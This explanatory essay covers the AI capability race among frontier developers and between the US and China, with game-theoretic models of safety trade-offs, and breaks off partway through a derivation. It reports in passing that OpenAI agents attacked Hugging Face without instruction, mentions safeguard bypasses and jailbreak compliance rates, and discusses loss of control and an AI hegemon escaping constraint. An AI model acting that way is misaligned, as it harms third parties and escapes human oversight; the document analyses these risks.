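# Unilateral capability races among leading AI developers, and the limits proposed on them

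## What is a unilateral capability race, and who is in one?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Each company decides for itself how fast to improve its models, how much to test them and when to release them. A *unilateral capability race* is competition in which each developer decides on its own to try to be first or dominant, without agreed limits on pace or safety. Any number of developers can take part, since "unilateral" means that each makes its decisions alone.

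The race among leading AI developers is unusual because some of the people leading it consider the product dangerous, and give the danger as a reason to stay in front. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would build carefully and succeed commercially, which would lead companies to compete on safety. He calls this a *race to the top*. The plan only works if Anthropic stays near the front, since a careful company that falls far behind has little influence on others. But its rivals are also trying to stay near the front. If a careful developer's effort to lead makes models harder to control, or drives rivals to speed up, it may defeat its own purpose.

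### The runners in December 2026

The race has two levels. Companies compete for customers, researchers, capital and the best model, while states, chiefly the United States and China, compete for economic and military strength. The difference matters for any attempt to slow down, because a government can impose rules on the companies under it, but no higher authority can impose them on the United States and China.

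Three American companies lead the race. They are Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with ChatGPT and its GPT models, and Google with Gemini. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, with Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba in between. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also build models but have a much weaker position in the market. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 44 major models in 2026 from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 12 of them in the six weeks to 18 November. That total includes small, cheap models, so it measures how often companies release models rather than how fast capability grows.

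Who is ahead depends on what one counts. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google as the two leaders on financial grounds. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock market listing and a private placement, Google owns its chips, cloud and channels to customers, and OpenAI had operating losses 24 times Anthropic's in the last quarter. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had also described a two-company race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, which had equal model scores of 174 and were not far apart on annualised revenue ($81 billion against about $70 billion).

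Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the United States and China as the two dominant states in AI. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15%. The US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The American position therefore depends on companies that the government does not run. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it.

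The two governments are competing while also holding talks. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and tightened these restrictions again in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi agreed that same week that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nothing published so far limits how fast either country's companies may improve their models.

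### How each race justifies the other

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Asia Times, opens by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance". In November 2026 Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China, which makes the contest between states a reason to leave the companies unrestrained.

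Company leaders extend the argument from companies to countries, using the prospect of a Chinese victory to justify an American company's place in the race. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 passage in which Amodei named China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, provided that China did not overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

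A reason for the United States to stay ahead of China is not a reason for Anthropic to stay ahead of OpenAI. If only one of them slowed, the national lead would stay about the same. If all the American companies slowed by less than their lead over China, the country would still be ahead. Defenders of the race can answer that domestic competition produces the national lead, and this argument has some merit. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press article in The Times of Israel, credits competition with part of the recent progress. But it also lists profit and the companies' stock market plans among the obstacles to slowing down, and neither has much to do with China.

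In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Pacing* means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they do not ask for one now. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

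This is strong evidence of what insiders believe, since some of the signatories help to set the pace themselves, but weaker evidence that no developer can slow down alone. Signing required little of them, and "we cannot slow down by ourselves" is a comfortable belief for an executive whose company profits from speed. One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. Developers also seem to have slowed somewhat without a treaty. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, but stressed that no formal agreement existed. The lull ended within three months, with the three flagship releases of November.

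Anthropic followed the same pattern in September. It committed on its own to admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer, but left limits on pace to agreements with other companies and with governments.

### What the winner would win

"Dominance" can mean at least three things, and people who favour racing often shift between these meanings. The mildest is market leadership. Anthropic has something like it among business customers, with 55% of enterprise spending on language model APIs, according to a figure Pejic cites. Market leadership brings revenue and perhaps influence over industry practice, but customers can leave.

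Establishing who controls the best models is harder than it sounds. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5, because he finds Astra less useful in many ways, though more intelligent. Superiority is usually measured by the *lead*, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

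Another meaning is *decisive strategic advantage*, superiority so great that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. For example, Segal writes that laboratories with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Two companies with equal model scores do not have this advantage over each other. The Action Plan nevertheless mixes the meanings when it promises that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.

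Those who fear or want a decisive advantage think a modest lead could become one through *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable models. It is "full" when no human takes part. Amodei says it is "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet in fully autonomous form, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

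A little arithmetic shows why this makes first place look so valuable. Suppose two developers follow the same growth path, the follower *L* months behind, and capability doubles every *d* months. At any moment the leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of twelve months, that is a factor of about 1.4. Now let AI models take over much of the research, so that the doubling time falls to two months. The same six-month lead is worth a factor of 8. The follower is no further behind in time, but what the leader can do with those six months has changed completely. (The numbers are invented, and capability has no agreed unit.)

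The calculation assumes that the follower cannot copy, steal or buy what the leader has, and that progress does not stall for lack of chips or ideas. Segal warns that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress, though he also thinks that rapidly self-improving systems could leave the rest permanently unable to catch up with the leading powers. Even a modest chance of the factor of 8 is enough to tempt a developer to race. The same mechanism also makes being first more dangerous, because capability could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the models, which is the danger the July signatories had in mind. One proposed limit is a *waiting period*, a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable.

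### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up racing because each fears the other's lead, even when nobody wants to win. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

Take two countries, A and B. Each could speed up work on AI tools that find flaws in software, in order to repair its own networks. The same tools would find flaws in the other country's power grid, and neither can tell from outside which use the other intends. Let these made-up scores stand for how secure each country ends up, A's first:

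| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A speeds up** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best. But if A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and speeding up is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. A therefore does better by holding back only when *p* is above one half. If each country puts the probability below that, both speed up and get 1 instead of 3, even though neither is aggressive. The outcome in this example depends entirely on trust, and an agreement that each side could check would help by raising *p*.

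Washington and Beijing have little trust in each other. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown together with chip controls, Xi dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-linked Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development. Amodei meant the proposal as a safety measure, but to the other side it looked like an attempt to lock in an advantage, and with the chip controls attached it was arguably both. Trump concedes that such measures invite a response. He said in November that if the United States will not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

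The dilemma may not fully explain the race, though. In its pure form, both sides want only safety and misread each other. Trump's preamble to the Action Plan, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A rival who feels threatened by that has understood it correctly, and reassurance will not help unless the aim changes. Other powers may then turn to *balancing*, which means acting alone or in coalition to offset a strong or threatening power. A state or company *overreaches* when it pursues power beyond the point where the costs and the resistance leave it less secure. The alternative is *strategic restraint*, a dominant actor's choice to accept limits on its power so that others will accept its position.

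### Three aims that racing might undermine

The claim that racing for dominance defeats itself is vague unless we specify which purpose it defeats. A careful developer that wants the lead usually has three purposes in mind.

A leading AI developer wants to keep control of its models, so that they do what it intends and stop when told to. OpenAI's agents failed that standard in July 2026, when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. The developer also wants to protect its models from theft and misuse, which are threats from people rather than from the models' own conduct. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted and to certain enterprise customers. That model has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than its twin, Fable 5.2. Finally, the developer wants its country to be secure against rival states.

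A company might guard its models perfectly against thieves and still lose control of them. Secrecy helps prevent theft but hinders the outside evaluators who could notice a loss of control. A company and its government can also disagree about what national security requires. Segal recounts that, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran. So evidence that haste weakens a developer's testing is relevant to the control of models but does little to show whether an American lead deters China. Evidence about deterrence is similarly little help in judging whether developers can control their models.

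### If AI is a normal technology

People who see AI as "normal technology" reject the assumption, made so far, that a lead in building models turns into power. They think AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform economies, but over decades, and that people can keep it under control as a tool without drastic policies. They distinguish inventing new methods from turning them into products and getting organisations to use them. Invention can be quick, but adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise around the technology, and slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff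 and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

If they are right, being first gives no company or country a decisive strategic advantage, which removes the best excuse for cutting corners on safety. A company that invents something six months early gets six months of extra sales. A country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first, as middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope. Competition could still produce shoddy and harmful products, as it does in other industries, and the remedy would be ordinary regulation. Proponents add that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm in such a world. Helping one careful developer pull far ahead of everyone else looks like such a measure, since it would concentrate power to prevent a danger that, on this view, does not exist.

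The adoption figures are more than two years old. A larger problem is that the friction this view relies on lies mostly between a developer and the rest of society. A developer that uses its own model for its own research does not have to persuade outside institutions, such as hospitals, to adopt it, and this is the use Amodei means when he says that self-improvement is starting. Attackers do not wait for regulators either. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI research done by AI meets bottlenecks of its own, such as scarce chips or experiments that cannot be sped up. If it does, AI could still turn out to be a normal technology even though the laboratories move fast. The race between states might continue anyway, because governments act on what they believe is at stake, and Trump believes that whoever wins in AI wins overall.

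## Why might a careful developer's lead make AI safer?

People who want a careful developer in front think that whoever builds the most capable models will gain a great deal of power, and that somebody will build those models whatever any single company does. If so, a cautious company that drops out only gives up its place to a less cautious one. Amodei and Anthropic have made the fullest case for staying in. They argue that a leader can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices, has time to spend on safety, and can keep authoritarian governments from being first.

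These arguments depend on different kinds of lead, and a company can have one without the others. Any company near the front can influence its rivals. To gain time, a company must be months ahead of the nearest rival that refuses to wait. Keeping authoritarian governments from being first requires only a national lead, no matter which company holds it.

### How a leader could pull its rivals upwards

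In the race to the top, as Amodei (2026) describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a company shows that responsible practices are workable, and market-like forces then push the rest of the industry to adopt them. He denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. Many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and risk analyses that should help outsiders oversee the industry.

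A lead can also help a careful developer influence policy. Legislators will find it harder to believe that a safety rule is unworkable if a frontier company already follows and supports it. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei counts Anthropic's role in SB 53, a California AI safety law, among nine decisions that he says made AI safer at a commercial cost.

Amodei has given different accounts of how far ahead a company must be for this to work. In the October post that Constantin reported, he said that the strategy only works for a company at the frontier. In a footnote to his November essay, he writes that the race to the top still works "to some extent" without first place, but less powerfully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, emphasizes the footnote. He points out that if a company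 can race to the top from second or joint first place, the wish to influence others is no reason to try to win.

### A coalition of democracies in front

The argument about authoritarian governments does call for winning, at least by a country or group of countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of it in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Developers could then run a vast number of copies, which might compress a decade of progress in methods into a year or less. He argued that the country ahead at that moment would gain a decisive military advantage. He also wanted a lead for the sake of safety, because a lead of a year or two, unlike one of two months, would let a country slow down at the most dangerous stage. He wanted the laboratories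 to guard their secrets far better and expected the US government to take charge of the work. Two and a half years later, private companies still run frontier development in America, although their models now help build the next ones.

Amodei set out his own plan, which he called an "entente" strategy, in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to become militarily superior and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. The coalition would grow this way until its remaining opponents were better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage could be enough to start with.

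In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of American frontier models in some respects, and at lower cost. Amodei (2025) had just urged the incoming Trump administration to secure "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls on chips more important. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, a Spanish news report on an interview he gave soon afterwards, Amodei wanted the United States to use export controls to stay two years ahead of China and to spend part of that time on safeguards. He feared that if the two countries were level at every stage, nothing would stop either from pushing on.

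Anthropic has kept to this position. Testifying to the US Senate on its behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and prevents *distillation*, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and democracies have time to set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States does little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

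Anthropic argues that a larger lead would improve safety because, when rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company also believes that China is more likely to cooperate on safety when the United States has a large advantage. As evidence that it matters who leads, it cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

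These figures support the claim that Chinese developers took fewer precautions, but they don't show whether American developers would take more precautions if they were further ahead. The safety benefit depends on whether they would.

A country can lengthen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival down. If it goes faster, it also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner and may have no more time for safety work than before. Most of what *2028* proposes, such as export controls and measures against distillation, would slow the rival instead, which is a strength of the plan that its critics tend to overlook. However, the company also wants democracies to adopt AI faster, and the entente would have its members scale up quickly.

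ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and sixteen months later Anthropic's date was 2028. A delay of a year or so does little to refute the forecast, given how much more capable the models have become. But Anthropic wants the United States to act within a short window and has not explained what the country should do if the predicted date keeps getting later.

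### A lead as a time budget

Amodei saw little use in slowing down in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his September essay, he compares trying to make those models safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used that time to work on alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend).

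A lead can pay for some of that time. Suppose a developer is four months ahead, or about 17 weeks, and puts off training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic announced a delay of at least that length in November 2026, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. How much of the lead is left depends on the rival:

| What the rival does in those six weeks | Lead left |
|---|---|
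| Waits as well | 17 weeks |
| Had been copying the leader for half its progress, and has nothing new to copy | 14 weeks |
| Carries on as before | 11 weeks |
| Speeds up by a third | 9 weeks |

(The example assumes that the leader makes no progress at all during the delay, which is too pessimistic, because a developer can go on with other research while it puts off a training run.)

If the rival carries on as before, the delay uses up about a third of the lead. Mathur reports Amodei's estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. By these estimates, no company could spend a year or two on extra safety work without losing its lead. If all the American companies slowed down together, they would have six to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. Only the lead that Anthropic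 hopes for in 2028 would be long enough, which explains why Amodei wants both pacing and export controls.

Safety work does not always take this much time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the best-known American safety bills mainly require the largest companies to disclose information, such as the internal document that sets out what their models may and may not do. Even a developer with no lead would have time to make such disclosures.

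A lead also doesn't make AI safer if nobody ever uses it to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". She thinks the problem is largely psychological. American policymakers keep finding new reasons to think that China is catching up, such as its supply of electricity or engineers, although its best models have consistently measured behind America's. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, reasoned this way when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). People who think like this will not slow down, however long the lead gets.

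### If China does not wait

The table's second row may describe China more accurately than the third. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid some of the wind. They train on the outputs of American models, use methods that American companies have already proven, and buy specialised training data a few months after American companies did, at a much lower price. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers lose some of these advantages.

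The article relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If capability grows with computing power as it has in the past, they should be about 13 months ahead. The observed gap is about seven months, and the think tank attributes the difference of about six months to distillation.

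Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth roughly three months. If American companies gave up half of their computing power to slow themselves down, they would lose about three months of a seven-month lead over China. ChinaTalk reaches much the same conclusion about limits on computing power and on automated research. It is more optimistic about rules that make companies test finished models for longer before release. These would barely reduce the American lead, and might increase it, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from.

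The figure for distillation is the weak point, because the think tank had little evidence to calibrate it and the companies are now trying to stop the practice. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown would then take less away from Chinese developers, because they would already be working without American help.

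### What Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos

Anthropic has one substantial example of using a lead for safety. Constantin, citing Amodei's October post, reports that Anthropic first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026. It did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

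The partners seem to have used the time well. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to the model than in all of 2025. A Chinese report on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), adds that Amodei says the four months gave many companies a head start on AI capable of powerful cyberattacks.

It is harder to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company delayed releasing a finished model but did not hold back its own research. Its staff could still use Mythos, and it was racing to get the model ready for the market, as Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* observed in May. So the delay probably lost Anthropic customers and revenue and shortened the time it had the best model on sale, but it need not have let anyone catch up in capability. Investors do not seem to have minded, since Anthropic's valuation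 rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion at the end of May, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, while the public still could not use the model. This makes the sacrifice look smaller than Amodei suggests, but it also supports his broader claim that a company can be careful and succeed commercially.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, on 9 June. *Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers on 12 June, after the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it over a reported way to bypass its safeguards. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after the first public release. Defenders with early access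 therefore had a few months to repair their software before someone without Anthropic's scruples had a similar tool.

### How long leads last

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its rivals needed about a year to match it. No American company seems to have led for that long since. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had joined them. By May 2026 Mythos had put Anthropic ahead, and by November three companies were releasing flagship models within ten days of one another.

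The gap between the countries has been more durable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months. Epoch counts from public release, which probably understates the American lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this. GLM-5.3 took eight months to come close to Mythos, which fits these estimates, although that comparison covers only one skill.

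Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also follow closely. In October 2025 Epoch put them about three months behind the best models on average. This figure can differ from the average for Chinese models because not all open-weight models are Chinese. For safety, this lag matters more than who leads, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Whatever a careful developer does with its own model, a comparable capability will be available without safeguards once that lag has passed.

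A careful company can therefore count on a lead of at most a few months over its American rivals, and only briefly. That may be enough to delay a release or to support the race to the top, which only requires being near the front. But it is not enough for the company to slow down on its own while it solves a hard alignment problem.

### Could a short lead become permanent?

Some people at Anthropic expect leads to work very differently in future. In 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued in public with Amodei and his colleague Sholto Douglas over whether a single company could come to dominate the economy. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls such a company an "AI hegemon", meaning one that uses superintelligence to acquire so much economic or political power that no rival or coalition could effectively constrain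 it. This is close to a decisive strategic advantage, but a company might achieve it through sales.

The essay's central idea is that power sustains itself beyond a certain threshold. An actor becomes a hegemon if it crosses that threshold before others can recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. A ten-year transition to superintelligence is therefore much less likely to produce a hegemon than a sudden one. A reader of the essay raised another concern. Large organisations have usually become unwieldy because people coordinate badly, but copies of the same AI model could coordinate far better than people, or than models from different companies. A company that ran on such copies might not meet the usual limits to growth.

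Recursive self-improvement is supposed to speed up the leading developer's progress, but by itself it widens only the gap in capability. The follower stays as many months behind as before.

The lead would become permanent only if the leader used that wider gap to stop the follower from catching up, or if the follower's own research never sped up as much. The leader could buy up the supply of chips, take the customers whose money pays for the follower's research, or sabotage the follower outright. The follower's research might also stay slower because it lacks the chips to run enough copies of its models, which Anthropic expects to happen to China if export controls hold. Companies with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, so "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", as the *2028* paper puts it. Models that do research would strengthen this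 effect.

There is little sign of it so far. American companies have sixteen times as much computing power but lead China by only about seven months. Claude already does 26% of Anthropic's research and development, according to 凤凰网, yet OpenAI and Google still release competitive models. Rivals have also begun to push back. The LessWrong essay presents a price war started by Meta, an alliance of large AI companies in support of open-weight models, and the US government's disputes with Anthropic as attempts to restrain a company that is growing too powerful. That reading is generous, since Meta and the others also had ordinary commercial reasons to act.

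A hegemon could still emerge later. According to the essay, the other companies and governments together are still stronger than Anthropic, but this could change before they form a coalition. The essay suggests watching companies' revenue growth and each country's share of the world's computing power.

The case for a careful leader would change if a company became a hegemon. Today a leader that grew careless would lose staff and customers to its rivals, and a government could step in. Neither check would work on a hegemon, so its safety would depend entirely on the people in charge staying careful and keeping control of the models. Another reader of the essay doubted that people would still be in charge, and thought that after a sudden transition the hegemon might not be human in any sense.

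### Did Anthropic's rivals copy it?

The best evidence for the race to the top is a series of practices that Anthropic adopted first and other developers then took up. In September 2023 Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Alberto reports that, soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would do the same.

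In both cases, though, the companies were also under the same outside pressure. The British government asked developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, days after Google DeepMind had published its own. OpenAI made its promise about evaluators in September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it had strong reason to let outsiders in. By the end of that month, the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Most plausibly, events and governments gave the companies a motive and Anthropic gave them a model to copy. That is a real contribution, but smaller than Amodei claims, and Anthropic may not have had to be in the lead to make it.

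Amodei's story about recruits would be stronger evidence, since it describes one company directly affecting another, but he is the only source for it and doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects it can mislead, because candidates have to fit in at Anthropic to get a job there. They may therefore praise a practice that mattered little to them, which gives a rival a false impression of its importance.

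Caution can also put a developer at a commercial disadvantage. Constantin reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's safeguards on biology are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers from Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. This was the most demanding promise in a policy document that its rivals had copied. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

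### The price of being ahead

Amodei wrote in November that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in dealing with it, but maintains that the company's record supports its strategy overall.

Mowshowitz argues, more harshly, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this encourages others to do both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how safe the "top" is, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals who copy them gain too little safety to make up for the time everyone has lost.

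Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose criticism prompted Amodei's October post, listed nine complaints about what Anthropic does with its position. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team to design the company's own chips, the growing share of research it hands to Claude, and changes to its safety commitments, according to 凤凰网. Calvin suggested that Anthropic's employees would have seen the same actions by OpenAI as proof of recklessness. Amodei answered with his list of nine sacrifices. The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up revenue for safety in some decisions and speed up the race in others.

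Other critics point to events before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and the journalist Karen Hao reports that he pressed for GPT-3 to be as large as possible to increase OpenAI's lead. Several colleagues favoured a more gradual approach. The reasoning then, as now, was that a careful group that got ahead could take its time before release. But GPT-3 showed other companies that scaling up language models worked, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and several Chinese companies joined the race with all their resources. By then Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI. Anthropic says it had trained the first version of Claude months earlier and had chosen not to release it, but this restraint did not prevent the rush.

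Amodei's defenders can reply that somebody would have scaled up language models anyway, but his critics doubt this, at least for the years in question. Google had invented the underlying technique but did not invest in it on a similar scale until ChatGPT alarmed its managers, and Chinese investors wanted to see a profitable product first. This suggests that the early work at OpenAI started the race sooner, perhaps by years, but it is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's effect today. Several companies are now at the frontier, with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them, so the departure of one would slow the field far less than it could have in 2020. It would also remove less of the competition that Amodei's critics complain of, and if Anthropic were the one to leave, it would lose whatever influence it has on the others.

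## How does competition change how much safety a developer chooses?

A leading developer can use its lead to work on safety or to stay ahead, and its choice depends partly on how close its rivals are. Economists and political scientists study this choice with mathematical models in which each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed. The models can show when a sensible developer would cut corners on safety, even if it fears a disaster as much as everyone else does, but they can't show how dangerous AI is, because the modellers pick most of the numbers themselves.

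### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins and builds its AI, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

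| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins, and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins, and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to losing.

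They then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams could reach one by gradually reducing their safety in response to each other.

### If nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A developer could be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

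Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The cut therefore gains the team ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The team has no reason to cut further once the gain equals the cost:

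*s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

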